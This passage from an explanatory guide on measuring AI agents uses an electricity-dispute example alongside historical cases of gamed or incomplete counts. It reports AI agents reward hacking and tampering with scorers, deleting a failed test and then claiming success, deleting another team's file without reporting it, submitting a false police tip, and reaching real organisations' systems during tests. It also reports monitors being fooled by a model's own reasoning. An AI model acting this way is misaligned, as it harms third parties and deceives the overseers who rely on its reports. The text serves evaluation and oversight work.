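The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2.5 to 12.5 percentage points. Over the month's 10,000 disputes, the agent produced an estimated 10,000 × 0.075 = 750 additional lasting resolutions, with a range of about 250 to 1,250. The agent reported 10,000 successes, but about 7,750 of them lasted, and the staff would have achieved about 7,000 lasting resolutions without it.

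Most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's side, where the supplier has checked only 400 cases. Checking 1,000 would reduce the margin to about 3.8 points.

Both the agent and the staff fell short of the supplier's 85% pass mark, but the staff fell short by twice as much. Without the holdout group, the supplier would have known only that the agent had missed the mark.

Spillover may affect the staff's 70%. The staff used to handle every dispute, and now they have only 1,000 a month. If all of them stayed on, they would have much more time for each case and might do better than they used to, in which case the supplier would underestimate the agent's gain over the old arrangement. The supplier can reduce this problem by giving the held-out disputes to about one in eleven of the former staff, so that each person has the usual workload.

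The 750 is also a net figure. The agent may have resolved every dispute that the staff would have resolved, plus 750 more. At the other extreme, it may have resolved 3,000 disputes that the staff would not have resolved and failed on 2,250 that they would have. Both cases fit the same two percentages, and the supplier can't tell which is true because it never sees both outcomes for the same customer. It can learn more by comparing the groups separately for each kind of dispute, such as faulty meters and wrong tariffs. It should choose the kinds before it looks at the results, because if there are enough of them, the agent will do badly on some by chance.

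## Look for harm outside the task and estimate how much was missed

Every figure the supplier has calculated so far comes from its own list of disputes, so none of them can include people who never disputed a bill. If the agent posts a credit to the wrong flat, the audit records a failed dispute, but nobody checks on the neighbour, who may spend the credit and then get a demand to repay it when the error is found.

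Planners choose a measure based on an action's purpose, so it covers the people and records the action was meant to change. Harm outside the task can affect anyone else, and those people often don't know an agent was involved, so they have no reason to contact its operator.

A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose the supplier stops collecting a debt while the customer disputes it, and resumes when the agent closes the case. If the agent closes a case with the bill still wrong, or closes the wrong customer's case, a household may lose its electricity over money it never owed. Fifty such disconnections in a month would lower the agent's 77.5% success rate by at most half a percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

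### 103 air strikes, seen from the ground

For *The Uncounted* (2017), published in the New York Times Magazine, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal spent 18 months investigating air strikes by the American-led coalition against Islamic State in Iraq. Many counts of civilian deaths start from reports of deaths, so they leave out strikes that killed no civilians and can't show what share of strikes killed civilians. Khan and Gopal instead started by choosing three areas that Islamic State had held: the centre of Shura, a small town that most people had left during the heavy fighting; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger town; and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They mapped the damage in each area and visited all 103 sites that they could identify as the result of an air strike.

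They interviewed witnesses and survivors at the sites, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They went door to door to find out where Islamic State members had lived. They also gave coalition analysts the coordinates and likely dates of the strikes, and tried to determine which ones the Iraqi air force had carried out.

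About one in five of the coalition strikes had killed civilians. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was about 31 times the acknowledged rate. In roughly half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size. At the official rate, a hundred strikes would include, on average, fewer than one that killed civilians. But the official rate covers the whole country, including strikes on open desert, while all three areas were built up. A strike on a moving car also leaves less to find than a strike on a house. Both differences could make 31 too high for Iraq as a whole. On the other hand, Khan and Gopal left out all strikes after December 2016 and all of western Mosul, which may have suffered the worst losses of the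 war. The comparison is closer in Qaiyara, where the coalition acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town and Khan and Gopal documented dozens from air strikes, though the Iraqi air force may have caused some of them.

The coalition could not have found the difference in its own records. Analysts judged most strikes from overhead video, in which they could see a roof collapse but not who was under it. They rarely visited a site or spoke to survivors. When somebody alleged that civilians had died, staff checked the allegation against the strike log, which was often too incomplete to confirm it or rule it out. The coalition counted a strike as killing no civilians unless it had accepted an allegation. It therefore treated missing evidence as proof when it calculated the official rate, as the Army did when it counted Patriot successes.

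One night in September 2015, bombs destroyed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. Razzo survived, but his wife, daughter, brother and nephew died. The coalition posted a video of the strike online and described the target as a car-bomb factory. The strike would have passed a state check, because the bombs hit the buildings the planners had chosen.

Major Shane Huff, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Khan and Gopal that the coalition was conducting "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had just given up command of the coalition, argued in Foreign Policy that September that outside counts of civilian deaths were vastly inflated. His objection has some force against counts compiled from news reports and social media, but less against counts based on visits to the strike sites. Huff may well have been right about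 precision, but precision describes how close bombs fall to the aim point, and in Razzo's case the aim point was a family's home.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a Toyota in Kabul. Central Command announced that it had hit a car carrying explosives. It cited "significant secondary explosions" after the strike as evidence, and said it had no indications of civilian casualties at that point. Three days later General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike", though he conceded that people other than the target had died.

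The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He died along with nine relatives, seven of them children. New York Times reporters went to the house, obtained security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling containers with water that day, and showed the damage to weapons experts, who saw no sign of a large second explosion. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike a mistake. A propane tank may have caused the second burst of flame.

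The analysts had looked for evidence that the car held a bomb, and a burst of flame seemed to provide it. The flame gave no information about who was standing beside the car. Khan later reported, from the military's own investigation, that some analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, so part of the failure was in how commanders used the evidence. The military took 19 days to correct its account, even though the strike was in a capital city with surviving relatives, cameras and foreign reporters. After a strike in a remote valley, it might never have corrected its first announcement.

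### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a Philadelphia police website received a tip about an unsolved murder, which Anthropic says its Claude model sent. The sender claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. But the sender left the name and contact fields empty, and the page contained no description to match, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.

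The writer was Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. In a test, not in customer use, Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen real web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or submitting anything "destructive". They didn't rule out filling in forms. The instructions listed only the kinds of harm that whoever wrote them had thought of, which didn't include a false witness statement.

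Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say that Anthropic told them on 7 October, although a note in the company's report gives 8 October. Until then the police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched the website's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and had never reached a homicide detective.

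Anthropic's record of the test could show that the model had written the text and submitted the form. Whether the tip reached detectives depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't run and couldn't see. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or given a grieving family false hope, and the model's log would have been the same. The police had the rest of the evidence, but it was in their spam, where they had no reason to look for an AI company's mistakes.

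Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other cases, and concludes that they had "minimal real-world impact". The tip does appear to have had little impact, but that was because the filter caught it, and the police haven't explained why it did. All the cases come from tests or Anthropic's internal use, and none from customers. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

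The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detecting it. Anthropic learned of the incident 72 days after the tip, and the police say they heard about it nine days later. Rules requiring faster reporting could have shortened only those nine days.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had already spent part of the summer looking for more serious harm. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. In these tests a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but in some tests a setup mistake had left a connection open.

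Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All three happened during testing, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. When Anthropic announced the incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

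One of the three companies had no connection with the exercise. The model had no information that this company existed when it took the action that affected it. An operator who checked only the model's intended target would have missed the harm.

The search took about a day, and Anthropic published its findings a week after starting. To work quickly, it used an AI agent to find the test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent review of the incidents, staff found a batch of test runs that the search had missed. Anthropic reported the miss in September. In one of those runs, which took place in January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 model had caused a fourth incident. It too happened during testing, without the usual safeguards.

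The missed runs were never in the pile that Anthropic searched, so a more careful reading of that pile would not have helped. After finding the fourth incident, the company cast a much wider net:

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity tests believed to have possible internet access | 141,006 | Three incidents in six runs |
| August, the missed batch | Number not given | A fourth incident, in one run |
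| Wider search, first stage: signs of internet access | About 481 million | 9.2 million flagged |
| Wider search, second stage: review by Claude | 9.2 million | The same four incidents and nothing else as severe |

The wider search included many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, as well as records from training. It found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four also resembled one another, since they came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the people who designed the search knew what they looked like. An unfamiliar kind of harm might have been harder to find.

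A model's own reasoning can also mislead a search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in the fourth incident, only 1% of the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was affecting an unrelated organisation. The model read a real person's personal information and continued until it used up its computing budget. Searching the transcript for signs of doubt would have turned up very little. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the three earlier incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led the monitors to classify the activity as safe. Since the reasoning is part of the agent's own account, a search for harm needs evidence from outside that account, such as the address of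 the computer the model contacted.

A company's search also misses any harm that appears only in records it leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The tests were run with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. The institute found the problem and reported it in August, but Anthropic's separate September assessment didn't cover it.

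Seven harmful runs in 481 million and nine in 43 are not comparable rates, because in most of the 481 million transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach anybody outside. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which the harm was possible. Anthropic's best guess at that number for the first search was 141,006, but this was also wrong.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that few other developers could carry out a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find something that had happened in January. The electricity supplier couldn't do it, but it can look in better places and estimate how much it has missed.

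### Begin with the people who might be harmed

The supplier can start with people, where Khan and Gopal started with towns. Before the agent starts work, the supplier should ask who else could be affected if something goes wrong. Its phone staff and the advice charity will probably know. They might mention a neighbour whose account number differs by one digit, a tenant whose landlord pays the bill, or a customer's elderly mother who opens the letters.

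To find harm to neighbours, the supplier can check a random sample of accounts in the same buildings as the agent's disputes for unexplained credits or charges. It can then check a second sample from the holdout group, in buildings where staff handled the disputes, to estimate how many of these errors would have occurred anyway.

When people come to the charity about an electricity bill, it can ask for their case number. Suppose that in two months it sees 60 people from the 10,000 disputes the agent handled and two from the 1,000 that staff handled, or six per thousand against two per thousand. Two visitors are too few to establish the staff's rate, but the supplier now has a reason to read the letters that the 60 people received.

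None of this will find a type of harm that nobody asked about. An open question, such as "What else has changed since you heard from us?", lets people mention one, and the supplier should record the answers even when they fit no category.

### What none in 400 means

During its 60-day check of the 400 audited disputes, the supplier also looked for wrongful disconnections. It found none, but that doesn't show that the agent never causes them.

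The usual formula for a margin of error fails here, so it's better to ask how common wrongful disconnections could be without any of them turning up in the sample. If a share *p* of all disputes leads to one, the chance that a randomly chosen dispute doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 400 in a row don't is (1 − *p*)^400. As *p* gets larger, a clean sample becomes harder to believe. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

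(1 − *p*)^400 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/400 = 0.75%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. So the audit is compatible with up to about 75 wrongful disconnections among the month's 10,000 disputes. This shortcut, the *rule of three*, works for any reasonably large random sample. If *n* sampled cases contain no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

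| Disputes checked, with no harm found | Upper limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 |

The figure of 75 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. But to show that its agent wrongly disconnects no more than one household per 10,000 disputes, a supplier would have to check about 30,000 disputes, or three months of the agent's work, and find no wrongful disconnections.

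The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every wrongful disconnection they review. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 150. Finding none among the staff's 1,000 disputes would still allow up to 30 per 10,000. So if the supplier finds no wrongful disconnections in either group, it can't tell which group causes more of them.

### How many cases nobody found

Random samples are a poor way to find rare harm, so the supplier now searches all 10,000 disputes. Its complaints department finds 20 wrongful disconnections. This list is probably incomplete, because some households pay what the supplier demands to get their electricity back and never say that the debt was wrong. Separately, an engineer searches the agent's logs for suspicious sequences, such as closing a case without checking the meter history, and finds 15 wrongful disconnections. Six cases appear on both lists, so the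 supplier knows of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 wrongful disconnections.

It can use the overlap to estimate how many more there are. Complaints had already turned up six of the engineer's 15 cases, or 40%. If complaints turn up 40% of *all* wrongful disconnections, then the 20 on the complaints list are 40% of the total, and the total is 50:

total ≈ (20 × 15)/6 = 50

On this estimate, 21 households have wrongly lost their electricity without the supplier knowing. Ecologists call the method *capture-recapture* and use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

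The clean audit is also consistent with 50 wrongful disconnections among the 10,000 disputes, because a random sample of 400 would include none of those 50 about 13% of the time.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only six matches. With five matches the estimate would be 60, and with seven it would be 43. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers gives (21 × 16)/7 − 1 = 47, with a 95% margin of about 20 either way. The lower end of that range, 27, is impossible because the supplier already knows of 29.

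A larger problem is that the calculation requires the two lists to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. Independence means that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the other. But a household that loses its electricity for a week is more likely to complain than one that loses it for an hour, and it probably leaves more entries in the log. A complaint can also create a log entry that the engineer's search then finds, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose three of the six matches arose only this way. Without them, the engineer would have found 12 cases, three of which were also on the complaints list, and the estimate would be (20 × 12)/3 = 80.

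The estimate can also be too high. If people mostly complain about errors that leave no trace in the log, the overlap will be too small. Some cases may have no chance of appearing on either list. For example, if the agent closed the wrong customer's case without recording the account number, and the family has since moved out, the 50 doesn't include that case.

Investigators have used the method, with more than two lists, to estimate deaths in war. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission documented about 24,000 deaths and disappearances from the conflict of 1980 to 2000, and in 2003 it estimated the total at about 69,000. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000, though statisticians who had worked on the original estimate disputed his method. Both estimates are far above the documented count, so the commission was right that it had missed many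 deaths, but the estimate of how many depends on assumptions about how the lists were related.

The supplier can avoid much of this argument by making one list random. It could take every household in its area that lost its supply in the period, whether or not anyone there had ever disputed a bill, draw a fifth of them at random, and investigate each one thoroughly. A random draw doesn't favor households that complain or leave clear traces. If the estimate of 50 is right, the supplier should already know of 29 in 50 (58%) of the agent's wrongful disconnections that it finds this way. If it knows of only a quarter, the true total is well over 50.

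### When most alarms are false

Suppose the true total is 50 wrongful disconnections. To prevent them, the supplier builds an alarm that checks each dispute as the agent closes it. The alarm goes off for 90% of the disputes that would lead to a wrongful disconnection and 1% of the others. How often an alarm is right also depends on what share of all disputes would lead to a wrongful disconnection.

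| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would lead to a wrongful disconnection | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Would not | About 100 | About 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | About 145 | About 9,855 | 10,000 |

The alarm goes off about 145 times and is right 45 times, or 31%. There are 199 harmless disputes for every harmful one, so even a 1% error rate on harmless disputes produces more than twice as many false alarms as correct ones.

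The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If only five disputes in 10,000 led to a wrongful disconnection, about 4% of the same alarm's flags would be correct. If there were still 50 wrongful disconnections but the alarm wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other disputes, 82% of its flags would be correct. When harm is rare, reducing false alarms usually raises this share more than catching the last few real cases.

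An alarm that is wrong two times in three can still be worth having. The supplier's 145 disputes a month are few enough for people to check. At ten minutes each, that takes about 24 hours of work and could keep the power on in 45 homes. But staff may get used to false alarms and start dismissing them without looking. Anthropic's first-stage scan was an extreme case of a sensitive alarm. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, of which seven, or about one in 1.3 million, belonged to the known incidents. One person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 85 years of full-time work, so Anthropic gave the second stage to a model.

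The supplier also has to find out whether its alarm catches 90%. It can test the alarm on the 29 known cases, but 15 of those came from a search of the logs. If the alarm checks the same logs for the same patterns, it will do well on those 15 and perhaps much worse on cases that leave no such pattern. The 14 cases found only through complaints are a fairer test.

Even if the 90% figure is right, five of the 50 disputes set off no alarm. They are mixed in with about 9,855 other cases that look fine, and a random audit of 400 cases from that group would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any of them.

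## Keep people and agents from gaming the measure

The supplier can trust the success rate from its 60-day audit, but so far nobody has gained or lost anything by it. If the supplier bases bonuses on the rate, or uses it to choose between versions of the agent, it will reward whatever raises the rate, including some changes that don't help customers.

*Gaming* a measure means improving the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The bomber crews of 1941 believed they had found their targets, so they weren't gaming the measure. American officers in Vietnam had more to gain from a wrong number than those crews did.

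### Counting the dead in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in South Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The war had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so headquarters tracked the *body count*, the number of enemy dead, and the *kill ratio*, the number of enemy dead for each soldier lost.

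The soldiers who had done the fighting made the first count. They often couldn't search the ground, and the enemy carried away many of its dead, so officers added estimates for bodies that nobody had seen. Two units could report the same bodies. Many guerrillas wore no uniform, so soldiers could count a dead farmer as a fighter. Each headquarters passed on a number that it couldn't check and had little reason to lower.

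Battalion and brigade commanders often had only about six months to earn a good report. Superiors compared units by body count, and some units posted scoreboards or rewarded kills with time off. Douglas Kinnard, an Army general who later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel explain a low count by saying the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, were getting harder to find. "Well, brigade commanders aren't," a senior general replied, according to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

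In 1974 Kinnard sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64% completed it. War Room's *Post-War Truth Telling* reports that 61% of respondents said body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress". Even if every general who didn't reply had disagreed, about 39% of all 173 would have called the counts inflated. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general's comment that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. The answers were anonymous, which made candour easier, but they don't show how much the counts were inflated.

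A unit could also raise its count by killing civilians. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. The division said that many guerrillas carried no weapon, or died at night or under fire from helicopters, when nobody could collect one. But according to The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club*, US advisers accused the division in 1969 of driving up its count by killing civilians. One US official told Newsweek that as many as 5,000 noncombatants had died.

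The best defence of the body count is that a war of attrition leaves few other measures. If the plan is to exhaust the enemy's manpower, headquarters needs to know the enemy's losses. The official American total of about 950,000 enemy dead for 1965 to 1974 wasn't absurd, given that Vietnam's government in 1995 put its side's military deaths at about 1.1 million. But the Vietnamese figure covers two decades and includes many deaths that no American unit counted. Even a roughly correct total can't show which units reported honestly, and superiors were using the counts to compare units.

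Some commanders ignored the pressure. HistoryNet recounts that General Frederick Weyand told an interviewer he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". He later became the Army's chief of staff, so not every career depended on a high count.

Larsen argues in *Substitute for Victory* that such measures survived because politicians used them to show the public that a war was going well, and military commands used them to fend off political interference. If Larsen is right, a more accurate count might have been unwelcome.

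### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South by truck, on a network of jungle roads through Laos called the Ho Chi Minh Trail. US aircraft hunted the trucks, mostly at night, with help from thousands of sensors that picked up engine noise and vibration. The crews were usually the only witnesses to their own hits, and they generally counted a truck as destroyed if it exploded or burned. For a time, a direct hit from a gunship's heavier gun was enough.

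In November 1967 pilots reported 531 trucks destroyed and 198 damaged in Laos, the highest monthly rate of destruction in two years. The US ambassador to Laos, quoted in a CIA memorandum, predicted that at this rate the whole stock of trucks for the trail "will be wiped out before the end of this calendar year". But the claims kept growing. *Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) gives the totals for three later dry seasons and two discounts that officials applied to such claims. The right-hand columns of this table show what would be left of each total after these discounts.

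| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Senate staff reported the 30% discount in 1971 and said even Air Force officers used a similar one. They added that the latest claim exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the claims by 75%.

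Daylight photographs showed far fewer wrecks than the claims implied. Airmen joked about a "great Laotian truck eater" that came out before dawn. As in Kosovo, the missing wrecks didn't prove the claims false, because the North Vietnamese cleared wrecks off the road and stripped them for parts. The embassy's comparison was also weaker than it sounds, because a country that keeps importing trucks can lose more in a season than it owns on any one day. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that North Vietnam had imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed, and concluded that this made the claims plausible but didn't prove them.

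A flat discount can't fix a gamed measure. Suppose one squadron destroys 40 trucks and claims 40, while another destroys 10 and also claims 40. Cutting every claim by 75% credits each squadron with 10 trucks, which is correct for the second but 30 too few for the first. The first squadron would have to claim 160 trucks to get credit for the 40 it destroyed.

Even an exact count would have been a poor measure of the campaign's success, because the purpose was to keep supplies and troops from reaching the South. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam after traveling the whole trail undetected. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, concludes that the campaigns of 1968 to 1972 did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

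### Why a headquarters might choose a bad measure

It's easy to conclude that headquarters was foolish to count bodies. Blanken and Lepore (2015), in *Performance measurement in military operations*, use a formal model to show how a reasonable choice can go wrong. Economists call the two players a principal and an agent, but here they are a headquarters and a field commander, to avoid confusion with AI agents. The model has these parts:

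1. Headquarters can't observe directly whether the operation is succeeding, so it has to choose among imperfect metrics.
2. It doesn't know what type of commander it has.
3. It is also unsure about the environment, including what it would take to succeed there.
4. Whichever metric it picks will both motivate the commander and inform headquarters.

The two functions in the last step can conflict. A metric motivates a commander best when he can change it quickly, but he may be able to do so by the wrong means. Blanken and Lepore show that uncertainty about the commander and the environment can lead headquarters to choose a metric that encourages harmful behaviour. The metric then makes headquarters too optimistic and can prolong the war.

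An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A war is either winnable or hopeless, and headquarters at first thinks the two are equally likely. An honest commander reports a high body count 80% of the time if the war is winnable and 20% of the time if it is hopeless. A careerist always reports a high count. Headquarters believes that 10% of commanders are careerists, but the true share is 60%.

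After one high count, headquarters works out the chance that the war is winnable. Because it started at even odds, it can divide the chance of a high count in a winnable war by the sum of the chances in both kinds of war:

- with 10% careerists, as headquarters believes: 0.82/(0.82 + 0.28) = 75%
- with 60% careerists, the true share: 0.92/(0.92 + 0.68) = 57.5%

So headquarters is too optimistic by about 17 percentage points. Now suppose the war is hopeless, a new commander arrives each year, and headquarters will withdraw after the first low count.

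| Share of careerists | Chance of a low count each year | Average length of the hopeless war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.25 years |
| 10% | 72% | 1.4 years |
| 60% | 32% | 3.1 years |

Headquarters is too optimistic in this example because it underestimates the share of careerists. If it knew the true share, it would interpret a high count correctly but learn little from it. It could instead survey villagers about their safety, which commanders would find harder to fake. But survey results change slowly and give an idle commander little reason to leave camp, so the body count can look like the better choice if headquarters worries more about idleness than about lying. Headquarters may also choose the body count because it wrongly believes that killing enough of the enemy will win the war. The count will then mislead even if every commander is honest.

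### How training can reward the score

Developers train many AI agents by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. If the model happens to find a way to get the score without doing the task, training makes that more likely too. NIST describes this problem, known as *reward hacking*, as settling on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

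Two older DeepSeek models give a rough idea of how strongly training can affect gaming. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through heavy reinforcement learning, and the related DeepSeek-V3 went through much less. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, V3 exploited loopholes about 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, according to a blog post by the technology firm Noqta (2026). The models differ in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

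An operator can create the same pressure without training anything. Trying several agents and keeping the one that closes the most cases favours agents that close cases without solving them.

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

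| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also don't predict how often an agent will cheat at a particular company, whose tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable model in Microsoft's test of business workflows but is only in the middle of this table, so operators shouldn't assume that a capable agent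 won't cheat.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the score harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. The company pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Evidence from real work is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and from traffic at Transluce, Zhang's organisation, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

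### Closed cases and quiet customers

Companies often judge customer-service agents by how many cases they close, or by the *deflection rate*, the share of customers who never reach a human. An agent can raise either number by solving problems or by making it hard to reach a human. The support agent that Stoianov and colleagues tested raised its deflection rate while fewer customers came back for help, so a high rate doesn't prove gaming.

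The supplier's measure is better than a deflection rate, but half of it can be gamed. Suppose the supplier starts paying the agent's developer for every dispute that leads to no new dispute within 60 days. The developer trains a new version on that score. In a later month, the supplier randomly splits its disputes between the old and new versions and audits 400 from each.

| | Old version | New version |
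|---|---|---|
| No new dispute within 60 days | 350 (87.5%) | 380 (95%) |
| No new dispute and a correct bill | 310 (77.5%) | 270 (67.5%) |

The new version scores 7.5 percentage points better on the measure that determines the supplier's pay, but 10 points worse on the supplier's full measure, with a margin of error of about six points. The auditors read the letters and find that the new version tells customers its decision is final and leaves out the phone number. The number of customers who stayed quiet but whose bills were not confirmed correct has risen from 40 to 110. The supplier therefore keeps the old version.

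### Four remedies and what they cost

The supplier could reward only *measures that the agent can't influence*. For example, it can recalculate bills from meter readings, because neither the agent nor the staff can change a reading. But the reward then arrives weeks late, and training may need thousands of scores a day. The reward also depends partly on luck, such as whether the meter works. Developers can protect a quick measure by hiding some of the tests from the agent, but this may not help much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating on programming problems and found that hidden tests added very little. Using a language model to judge the work was highly effective, but only in unambiguous cases.

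*Unannounced audits* let the operator keep a quick measure and check a random part of it. They deter people only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain from cheating. Suppose staff earn £2 for each closed case and the supplier audits 4% of cases. On average, 96 of every 100 false closures earn £2 each and the other four incur a penalty, so cheating pays unless the penalty is more than 0.96 × £2/0.04 = £48. If auditors recognise only half of the false closures they see, the penalty has to exceed £98. Large penalties are a problem because auditors sometimes punish honest mistakes.

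An AI agent has no wages to lose, so an audit changes what it does only if the operator uses the result to train or replace it. Training on audit results may teach the agent to fool the auditor. Operators can also warn the agent, which takes little effort and helps somewhat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The sternest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warning increased cheating in four. Some of the cheating also shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test system itself, so an auditor who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the warning's effect.

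Auditors can also plant a shortcut and see which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computing tasks, so software can count the cheating without a human or AI judge. The count covers only the planted shortcuts, and an agent that avoids them may have found others.

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it if they can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated when it had been accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If the supplier's agents can read one another's case notes, the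 supplier should remove a rejected cheat from the notes as well as marking it wrong.

The third remedy is to use *several measures that are hard to fake together*. In Speedy Express, the division reported almost 15 bodies for every captured weapon. Neither number was conclusive, but the ratio was a reason for suspicion. The supplier could track new disputes, correct bills and the total value of credits. An agent that silences customers will leave wrong bills uncorrected, and one that grants every request will run up the credits. Each extra measure costs money to collect, and the measures protect less once people know which ones are used. If headquarters had also rewarded captured weapons, units could have planted some.

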